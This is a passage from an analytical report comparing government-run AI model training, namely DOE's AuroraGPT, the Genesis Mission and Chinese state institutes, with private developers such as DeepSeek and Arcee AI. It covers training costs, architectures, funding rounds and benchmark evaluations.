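DOE's rules for sharing its machines also encouraged researchers to train small language models on too many nodes. INCITE, a program that awards computing time to researchers, favors jobs that fill at least 20% of a machine, or about 2,000 nodes on Aurora. A large simulation can use that many, but the easiest way to spread a small language model across more nodes is to process more text before each update to its weights. Beyond a certain amount, the extra text hardly improves the update, and training becomes unstable. A frontier lab would assign the number of chips that suits the model.

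National and private labs differ less in hardware failures. Faulty nodes ended at least five AuroraGPT jobs in two weeks, but Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model also stopped 419 times in 54 days. Meta's software recovered from 99% of those failures automatically, and Argonne has since built similar software. When a job on Aurora stalled without an error message on a Friday evening in May 2026, the software ended it after half an hour, swapped out a node and restarted the job with nobody on duty.

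AuroraGPT therefore reflects poorly on state-run training, although its budget was small for its goals. Three years after Argonne announced plans for a trillion-parameter model, the largest general language model it reported finishing in the new series had 2 billion parameters. The project's engineers did learn to run long training jobs on an unusual machine, and they publish their tools for others to use.

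### Continuing Llama's training on data that can't leave

Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, instead continued training models that Meta had already trained, the Llama 3 models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026, *From Pilots to Production*). The first trials used scientific papers that had appeared after Meta finished collecting its training data, with the papers split evenly among the three sites.

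The arrangement lets the laboratories train a shared model without sharing their documents. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own text and sends the changed parameters to a central server, which combines the changes and sends the result back for the next round. Someone with access to the parameters may still be able to extract information about the documents, so the laboratories also review what they release. The laboratories have since moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data from all three sites.

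In the trials with the 8-billion-parameter model, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32, and the AMD nodes kept up with Nvidia's. The main difficulties were in the connections between sites. A copy of the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which strained the computers handling the exchange. In a separate project, researchers used chemistry data to fine-tune an older Llama model on four DOE supercomputers at once. The shared model made better predictions than any model trained at a single site, but training it required reserving all four machines together. When the researchers used the normal queues, waiting could take longer than training.

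Starting from Llama saves the laboratories the most expensive stage of training, which Meta has already paid for, so their own budgets include only the cost of what they add. This is a sensible use of public money, but it does not show whether a laboratory could have produced the original model as cheaply as Meta did.

### Papers, products and scientific data

Lockwood suspects that the laboratories' incentives are poorly suited to building large models. Many DOE researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, so they spend a lot of time on writing, review panels and presentations. Engineers at AI companies gain more by shipping features that customers use. Companies also employ more full-time engineers per manager. The two groups find it hard to cooperate because an engineer with a customer deadline has little reason to help with someone else's paper.

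The Frontier experiments fit this description well. They ended in a paper about training, and a company would have had little use for them unless a model followed. AuroraGPT fits only in part. Thakur's list of intended results is mostly datasets, software and evaluations, along with "research grade" models. But Foreman's team has spent its time keeping training jobs running, which is the kind of work Lockwood finds lacking at the laboratories. The weapons laboratories went further and put their system into regular use. Their staff had an immediate need for it, and no company could train on the classified material.

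The laboratories do better with models for particular sciences, such as AERIS and MatGPT. MatGPT is a family of language models for materials science, some with about a billion parameters. Researchers trained them on Frontier for the *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024). Lockwood notes that the successful science models typically have a few billion parameters and can finish training in a couple of hours. Scarce computing matters much less at this size. Good data matters most, and the laboratories have decades of measurements and simulation results, as well as scientists who can tell when a prediction is wrong. The laboratories may well be the cheapest producers of such models, though nobody has compared their full costs with a company's.

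Lockwood criticizes DOE for mixing up general language models with small scientific ones. Presentations would promise models with a trillion parameters and then cite the success of the small scientific models. He also argues that a language model specialized in one field usually performs worse than a larger general one, which weakens the case for AuroraGPT's smaller versions. He advised DOE to leave building the largest models to industry and to use those models, together with its own data, to generate training text for small ones. DOE's current program comes close to this.

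### The Genesis Mission and its money

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The program aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years (Department of Energy, 2026). To do this, it includes universities and companies in the laboratories' work with their supercomputers and data.

The first large awards followed within weeks. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that $320 million would go to AI projects in science, largely at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that in July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and DOE named the first 278 projects.

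That is much less than it would take to compete with the frontier labs. Anthropic spent almost twice as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The federal money also serves many purposes, and the government's list of challenges for the program includes weapons design, the power grid and the causes of chronic disease. Only a little over $250 million for the July awards came from DOE's own budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Department of Defense expected to commit more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year, with over $1.3 billion to follow.

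Companies are also contributing, mostly in kind. In October 2026, eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, and says Anthropic and Google are also taking part. A credit probably costs the company less than its face value, and it introduces researchers to a product they may later pay for. DOE had also required large teams to have a private partner before applying for funding. The 278 projects involved more companies than universities or laboratories.

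Most of the research is far from general AI. In October, the Department of Energy (DOE) added $159 million for 12 larger projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One will build a digital copy of a fusion device, another will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and a third will help laboratories run particle accelerators. By then, DOE had selected 297 projects in the program's first year.

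It is disputed whether all of this research is additional. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) described significant budget cuts at agencies that lead the government's AI work. There were also reports that the office of Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, was diverting research funds to it. Gil pushed back on those reports in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If money did move from other research, the results those projects would have produced would have to be subtracted from what Genesis adds.

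### Genesis-Science-1

In July 2026 DOE returned to the idea of a trillion-parameter model for science, but this time it left the training to Arcee AI, an American startup that trains open-weight models. Their joint project is called Genesis-Science-1, or GS1. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee promises a model of the "trillion-parameter class", based on the next generation of its Trinity models. Anyone will be able to download the model, which Arcee planned to release later in 2026.

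In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee AI commits to securing the computing, preparing the training data, pretraining and post-training the model, and building the software that lets it use scientific tools. DOE scientists will supply material, choose representative tasks, design evaluations and check the results.

The scientists' part matters because reinforcement learning needs realistic practice tasks. GS1 is supposed to train on problems like those researchers inherit from each other, such as old Fortran code, a half-finished series of simulations and records that contradict one another. It has to determine which result is reliable, repair the code and leave a record that another researcher can check. Few companies could assemble such tasks without the people who do this work every day. The national laboratories would thus contribute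 to the stage of training that has recently produced large gains at the frontier labs.

The schedule is also much shorter than that of a DOE supercomputer purchase. Outside contributors of scientific text and code had to apply by 14 August and, if selected, deliver by 28 August. Contributors of practice tasks had until 25 August to apply and 14 September to deliver. But the laboratories' own material must first pass a release review, which could slow the part of the project that makes GS1 different from Arcee's other models.

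Arcee, the partner DOE has chosen, works faster than DOE's laboratories and has trained larger models than Argonne has. In six months it worked its way up to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them on each token. Pretraining on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 14 times as many as AuroraGPT's longest run. Arcee is still some way behind the frontier, since the hypothetical frontier model would take about 23 times as many operations as Trinity Large.

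Arcee's main argument for the project is that it gives laboratories control. A laboratory may need to keep the same version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it on a network without outside connections. It can do all of this with an open-weight model, but with a closed commercial model it depends on the company's terms. A laboratory might reasonably accept a weaker model in return for that control, so comparing only capability per dollar would leave out part of what DOE is getting.

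That comparison would be difficult in any case, because Arcee and the Department of Energy (2026) don't say in their announcements what the project costs or who ultimately pays for the computing. If Arcee's investors pay for most of it, GS1 is not strictly a state-directed program, even though DOE helps set its goals, and a low public cost would partly reflect Arcee's spending.

### Models from other companies

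DOE has also arranged to use open models from Reflection AI, another American startup. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, the company will provide models that the laboratories can customize with their own data. Reflection will use DOE's computers as this work expands across Genesis projects, whereas Arcee supplies its own computing for GS1. Reflection had not yet publicly released a frontier open-weight model when it and DOE announced the deal, so DOE was relying on the company's plans, much as it had relied on unfinished chips for Aurora.

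The laboratories also use closed models from the frontier labs. In February 2025 about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. According to Thakur, one aim was to help the companies improve their models, which the laboratories expected to benefit their research. Argonne runs a service that gives researchers access to language models, and by September 2025 it offered about 30. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the others came from companies, including Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI.

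*Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy (DOE), sets out the official plan. DOE uses the best reasoning models from US companies as the basis for its AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a research task on their own. The laboratories tune some of those models, train specialized models for fields such as materials and biology, and develop tests of scientific validity and safety.

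### Darío Gil's account and what DOE has conceded

Gil, who led IBM Research before joining the government, doesn't present this as a retreat. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said the government should be "much more proactive" about AI. He wants it to shape new technologies before a crisis occurs or a competitor such as China gains an advantage. In Nuwer's interview *Darío Gil* (2026), he compared AI and quantum computers to the telescope and the microscope, as new instruments for understanding very complex things. On this view, DOE should judge its spending by the discoveries that scientists make with AI, and it can leave much of the model building to companies.

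This explains most of what the laboratories now do, but not AuroraGPT. Argonne planned a general model with a trillion parameters and had one of the world's largest supercomputers to train it on, but by August 2026 it had not got an 80-billion-parameter version past its first steps. DOE then gave a job of the original size to a startup. Whatever the reasons, the division of labor in practice concedes the pretraining of large general models to private companies.

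The concession is weaker evidence of what a government could achieve if it fully funded the attempt. AuroraGPT relied on internal research money, a shared machine and chips that few other AI developers used. The laboratories also pay well below the frontier labs. Oak Ridge's tests suggest that public engineers can use their chips about as efficiently as private engineers can, at least for a few hours. No national laboratory has yet had a large permanent team, a machine of its own for months and an order to deliver a finished frontier model.

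## DeepSeek: what its low training costs include and who paid

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, had a permanent team, its own AI chips, and a founder who wanted finished general models, all of which the US national laboratories lacked. When it released its model V3 in December 2024, it put the training cost at $5.576 million. That figure covers only a small part of what DeepSeek spent, and the money was private. Many governments could pay $5.576 million out of a minor research budget, so the figure alone makes strong models seem within their reach.

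### A private laboratory with little need for customers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had also founded. High-Flyer paid for everything until 2026, with no outside venture capital, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek released its models as open weights and charged developers little for access. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying "Money has never been the problem for us", and what held him back was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

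In those years the Chinese government neither set DeepSeek's goals nor supplied its main funding, so the company's record is evidence about non-commercial research, not about state laboratories. A government could copy some of its advantages, such as patience and freedom from product deadlines, but would find it harder to act as quickly as a single owner. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted exports in October 2022, and it needed no tender or formal approval.

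Liang told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in a 2024 interview that most of his researchers were recent graduates of leading Chinese universities or doctoral students near the end of their studies, and that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from abroad. He said managers didn't assign work in advance. Researchers picked their own problems, used the company's chips without asking for approval and recruited colleagues when an idea looked promising. A team spent several months turning one young researcher's idea into the compressed attention method described below.

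The founder's account of his own company probably leaves out some of the difficulties. Still, the arrangement he describes differs sharply from the one at DOE's laboratories, where researchers apply for time on a shared machine. Hiring young people wasn't necessarily cheap. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek had offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, which few public pay scales would permit.

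### What the $5.576 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost by multiplying the hours used on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
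| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. A government that had to buy such a cluster at, say, $30,000 per chip would spend over $60 million before training began. The company says the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also leaves out salaries, the preparation of the training text and idle time on the chips.

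The post-training figure looks especially small because V3 got part of its reasoning ability from another DeepSeek model. DeepSeek trained V3 on worked solutions from an R1-series model, and V3's total doesn't include that model's cost.

The reported training cost of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous after its release in January 2025, excludes the cost of V3, the pretrained model it was built on. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek reported that the training took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers reinforcement learning on R1 and on R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor also built on V3, and generating some training examples. Adding the published cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the research behind either model.

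Estimates of the full cost vary widely because they measure different things. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, all of that computing cost $25 million to $58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had about 50,000 Nvidia chips and $1.6 billion of servers. The $1.6 billion is almost 290 times the cost of V3's final run, but the servers were also used for other models, for answering users' questions and for High-Flyer's trading. DeepSeek has not published accounts that would show the full cost. A state that wanted to repeat V3 from scratch should plan to spend at least tens of millions of dollars, and much more if it also had to build up the hardware and the team.

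### Where the savings came from

Even with these corrections, V3's final run was unusually cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares it with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek used one eleventh of the 30.84 million chip-hours Meta used, even though Meta had a better chip, the H100.

Most of the difference comes from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most layers contain 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and one more that processes every token. A routing step scores the 256 experts for each token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge in its many parameters while using only as much computation per token as a model with 37 billion.

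The experts sit on different chips, so if the routing step sends too much work to a few of them, their chips become overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but the penalty made the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the routing step selects, but not how much weight their outputs get.

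The second saving is in memory. To produce the next token, a language model needs a set of numbers, the keys and values, for every token that came before. In a long conversation, these take up much of a chip's memory. V3 multiplies the data for each token by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector, stores only that vector and a small record of the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values when needed. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes large amounts of practice text.

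DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which is up to twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on these chips. To avoid rounding errors like those in AuroraGPT, it kept the main copy of the parameters at 32 bits and did the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. The team reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during the run.

The H800 was also harder to train on because Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips to satisfy US export rules. Mixture-of-experts models use those connections constantly, because tokens must be sent to their experts and back. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code and scheduled the work so that chips processed one batch of text while the data for another was in transit. They also saved enough memory to avoid splitting single layers across chips, which had slowed Oak Ridge's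 training.

The formula for training compute puts V3's pretraining at 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama's took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11.5 times as many, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Both ran at almost the same pace, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, so nearly all of the saving over Llama came from activating fewer parameters. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication code let DeepSeek use this design on hampered chips without falling below Meta's speed. That took great skill, but the techniques are public, and a state program could adopt them if it had similarly skilled engineers.

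Comparing V3 with Llama also flatters DeepSeek, because by 2024 other American developers had become more efficient than Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly what the usual decline would predict. With the sixfold annual decline described earlier, a lag of seven to ten months cuts the compute by a factor of 2.8 to 4.5, so if V3 was on trend, the older model should have cost $16 million to $25 million. Amodei put the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which would place V3 on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. He competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, but his estimate needs no special assumption beyond what his own company's model cost to train.

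### V4 and the eight-month lag

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ pretraining operations, three times as many as for V3. At V3's rate of operations per chip-hour, pretraining would take 7.9 million chip-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour.

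V4-Pro continues the earlier efficiency gains. With a million tokens in context, it needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the stored keys and values that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. Post-training became more elaborate, and the $16 million estimate excludes it. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them.

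The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated V4-Pro within days. It ran nine benchmarks from five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. CAISI then treated the models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

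p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI used software to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the answers, giving each field equal weight. On the resulting scale, a model's odds of solving a given task triple with every 200 extra points.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
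| Porting software to another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

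DeepSeek estimates the gap at three to six months. It reports reasoning scores for V4 above GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ mainly because they used different tests. CAISI notes that V4 looks about as good as models that were two months old on the tests DeepSeek selected. The gap was wider on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, and CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing any results.

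CAISI's method also has weaknesses. A single ability score assumes that one model is better than another across the board, but V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and lost badly in abstract puzzles. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each rest on one benchmark but count for a fifth of the result, and V4-Pro did poorly on both. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from only part of the tasks. With different weights, the lag could be a few months shorter. CAISI also has a stake in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which presented an earlier round of tests in September 2025, quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can repeat the public tests but not the private ones, which account for much of the gap.

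The follower adjustment estimates how much compute a frontier lab would have needed to reach V4-Pro's capability earlier, assuming average progress in methods. Reaching it eight months earlier would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 3.3 times what V4-Pro used. The estimates for three and six months are 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek did better than average progress only if the American models that came first used more compute than these estimates, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-5. V4-Pro's small training run therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek is more efficient than the frontier labs. It does show that a developer with restricted access to chips can keep up with the general improvement in methods, which no state laboratory described so far has done.

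### Cheap to use

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well and wasn't much more expensive per token. On the tasks that both models solved, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This was an improvement for DeepSeek over the tests of September 2025, when one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

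These are prices customers pay, so they include the developer's profit or loss and don't measure the cost of producing the model. The comparison is also out of date. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a Chinese commentary from November 2026, reports that DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's prices overall in August and now charges more at busy times. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites outside estimates that put the company's gross margin on tokens at up to 90%. If that is right, DeepSeek's prices were low because its models are cheap to run, and High-Flyer didn't have to subsidize every answer.

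### The dispute over distillation

American companies say part of DeepSeek's efficiency comes from copying. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to develop competing products. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and said they targeted Claude's reasoning and had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

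DeepSeek answered the first accusation during the peer review of its *Nature* paper, writing that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained some text written by other companies' models, which is hard for any developer to avoid. The denial is plausible for R1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users at the time. The denial does not cover the exchanges that Anthropic later reported.

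Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining text. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, though, so a small number of well-chosen examples or grades could still have helped. But Anthropic attributed almost ninety times as many exchanges to MiniMax, which did not overtake DeepSeek. Distillation may have saved DeepSeek some work in post-training, but it can't explain the low cost of pretraining, which follows from the number of active parameters and tokens.

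Others also borrow from DeepSeek. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron models. DeepSeek's license allows this, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. A state program could therefore legally train its models on DeepSeek's outputs, and its costs would then be lower partly because High-Flyer had paid for the original research.

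### After V4

DeepSeek has kept releasing models since April. DeepSeek's running list of releases (2025) dates the finished version of V4-Pro to 13 August 2026 and V4.1-Flash to 10 September, with an update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them on each token, a third as many as V4-Pro uses. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that V4.1-Flash beats Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. Brand and Lambert found that it offered the best performance for its price on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering.

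DeepSeek no longer clearly leads the developers of open-weight models. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Xiaomi, the phone maker, highest among open models on its index. Xiaomi had spent much more on reinforcement learning for that model than for the previous version. DeepSeek's strength in late 2026 is low cost at a given level of performance, so a program that needed the best available model would have to choose another developer.

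### Huawei's chips

The Chinese government's influence on DeepSeek first became visible in the company's choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after R1's success, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for running finished models. R1's planned successor, R2, missed its May 2025 launch, and DeepSeek's list of releases contains no model of that name.

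It is unclear how much of the delay was due to Huawei. According to the same report, preparing the training data was also slow, and DeepSeek did release improved versions of V3 that year. But nearly sixteen months passed between V3 and the preview of V4. Even a three-month delay is like wasting more than a third of a training budget, because at the usual rate of progress, a developer that starts three months later needs only 64% of the compute for the same result.

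DeepSeek is now trying again with Huawei's Ascend chips. According to 钛媒体, it adapted many of its basic calculation routines to Ascend while working on V4, and it is reportedly expected to pretrain V5 on the Ascend 950, with a release in 2027. This time the company has strong reasons of its own, because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in four months of 2026, more than five times the price in most countries (凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), retelling a report by The Information). At that price, Huawei's chips could be worth the extra engineering even if they are slower. Officials may have pushed DeepSeek toward Ascend too early, but American export controls have since made their advice look more reasonable.

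### The state as shareholder

In June 2026 DeepSeek sold shares to outsiders for the first time and raised about 51 billion yuan, or over $7 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The internet company Tencent contributed around 10 billion and the battery maker CATL around 5 billion. There had been speculation that a large state fund for the chip industry would lead the round, but it did not.

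The state-owned national AI fund invested only about 980 million yuan, but it was the only outside investor allowed to invest directly. All the others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and give up their votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. At the 400 billion yuan valuation given by Jiang's source, the fund's share is about a quarter of one percent, too small to outvote anyone. Still, the exemption gives the state a direct place among the shareholders, which DeepSeek refused to much larger investors.

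State-backed investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in October, up from 2% in June, according to 凤凰网. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the round at nearly $16 billion and reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. The telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, two investment banks and the insurer China Life each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL again invested the most, at 10 billion yuan each.

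The new shareholders didn't gain control. They invested through a second partnership, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and they have no votes in that partnership either. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, traces the partnership's management to a company that Liang owns 99% of. If the state investors hold 27% of the partnership, their stake in DeepSeek through it is a little under 5%.

DeepSeek is still not a state-directed program. Government-linked investors have supplied about 19% of the money from the two rounds, and a telecom operator that sells cloud services may simply expect a profit. But the government can influence the company without owning shares. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert note that open-source technology would get it automatically. Officials can also affect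 which chips DeepSeek can buy and whether it may list on the stock exchange. None of this has lasted long enough to affect the models, because the company released V4 before the first round closed.

### Why a frugal developer needed $16 billion

Liang had insisted for years that he didn't need outside money, then raised about 156 billion yuan in five months. The October round alone was roughly a thousand times the estimated cost of V4-Pro's pretraining. Much of the money will go into chips. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) lists model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as uses for the funding, and mentions a large data center that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia.

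Higher chip prices have raised DeepSeek's computing costs. At 19 million yuan for eight chips, a B300 costs about $355,000, or $13.50 an hour before electricity if DeepSeek runs it continuously for three years. Assuming a B300 does the work of two and a half H800s, the H800-hour that DeepSeek priced at $2 for V3 now costs it about $5.40. Pretraining V4-Pro on B300s would cost more than $40 million. The entire October round would buy about 44,000 B300s, equivalent to about 110,000 H100s. That is less than a fifth of what the smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates had at the end of 2025.

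DeepSeek also has to serve its customers. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by September, more than double the level a few months earlier. 钛媒体 argues that efficiency lowers the cost of each task without necessarily lowering total costs, because better and cheaper models attract more use. DeepSeek also has to continue research on its next model, and the results are uncertain.

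The fundraising only partly reflects need. DeepSeek twice raised its target as investors competed to take part, and 凤凰网 reports that the company wanted reserves in case the AI boom ends. Analysts cited in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) expect it to go public soon, and it hired its first chief financial officer in September. With the new money, DeepSeek has already widened its ambitions. In May Liang told investors that the company had no interest in anything except making its models more intelligent, but by November it had agreed to invest in two robotics startups.

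Efficient training kept the cost of each run low, but DeepSeek still needed more computing power every year. A government that budgeted for a similar program based on the $5.576 million figure would soon run out of money.

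## China's state research institutes against its private AI companies

Chinese governments were paying for large AI models years before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek. The money went through research institutes, which recruit from the same universities as DeepSeek and China's other private developers and face the same American controls on chip exports. Comparing the institutes with these companies therefore holds more factors constant than a comparison across countries.

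### Four institutes and who pays for them

China's leaders had some reason to trust state-led development when they published their national AI plan in 2017. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the approach had worked in 5G, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced quickly, and AI looked like a similar industry. Officials knew AI from applications such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and didn't yet see what generative models could do. The government chose regional laboratories over a few national ones, and rich city governments provided much of the money. The Diplomat (2023) describes the early regional laboratories.

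| Institute | Founded | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | 2017 | Zhejiang province, with Zhejiang University and Alibaba |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Beijing's city government and the science ministry |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Guangdong province and Shenzhen |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai's city government |

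The state institutes had other tasks besides building the best general model, and some never had that task. Zhejiang Lab has put much of its effort into computing for science, including satellites that process data in orbit. Its language model for geologists, GeoGPT, comes in versions built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. BAAI and Peng Cheng did try to build the world's largest models.

### Wu Dao and PanGu

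BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, and The Star (2021) called it the world's most sophisticated language model. More than 100 scientists from several organizations worked on it. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and handled both text and images. It came only three months after Wu Dao 1.0, according to Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*. To work that fast, the researchers first wrote FastMoE, an open-source system for training mixture-of-experts models that ran on ordinary graphics chips.

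Wu Dao's parameter count made it look further ahead than it was. Like DeepSeek's V3, it used only some of its parameters on each token, and a model of this kind can be huge even if it received little training. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* lists an even larger BAAI model, BaGuaLu, with 14.5 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. BaGuaLu was mainly a test of whether a Chinese supercomputer could train a model that large, much like Oak Ridge's short runs on Frontier.

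Companies were also building models of this size. Alibaba announced a trillion-parameter version of its M6 model in the same month as Wu Dao 2.0, and said it had needed only 480 Nvidia chips. The two models have no good common benchmark, but by parameter count, the usual measure at the time, the institute was level with the best company or slightly ahead.

Peng Cheng's large model, PanGu-α, came out in April 2021. According to *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on mental health chatbots that tested a smaller version, PanGu-α had up to 200 billion parameters, was trained on 1.1 terabytes of text and took first place on CLUE, a standard test of Chinese language understanding. The training ran on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips and used Huawei's software. Huawei's engineers did much of the work, so PanGu-α was at least as much Huawei's model as the laboratory's.

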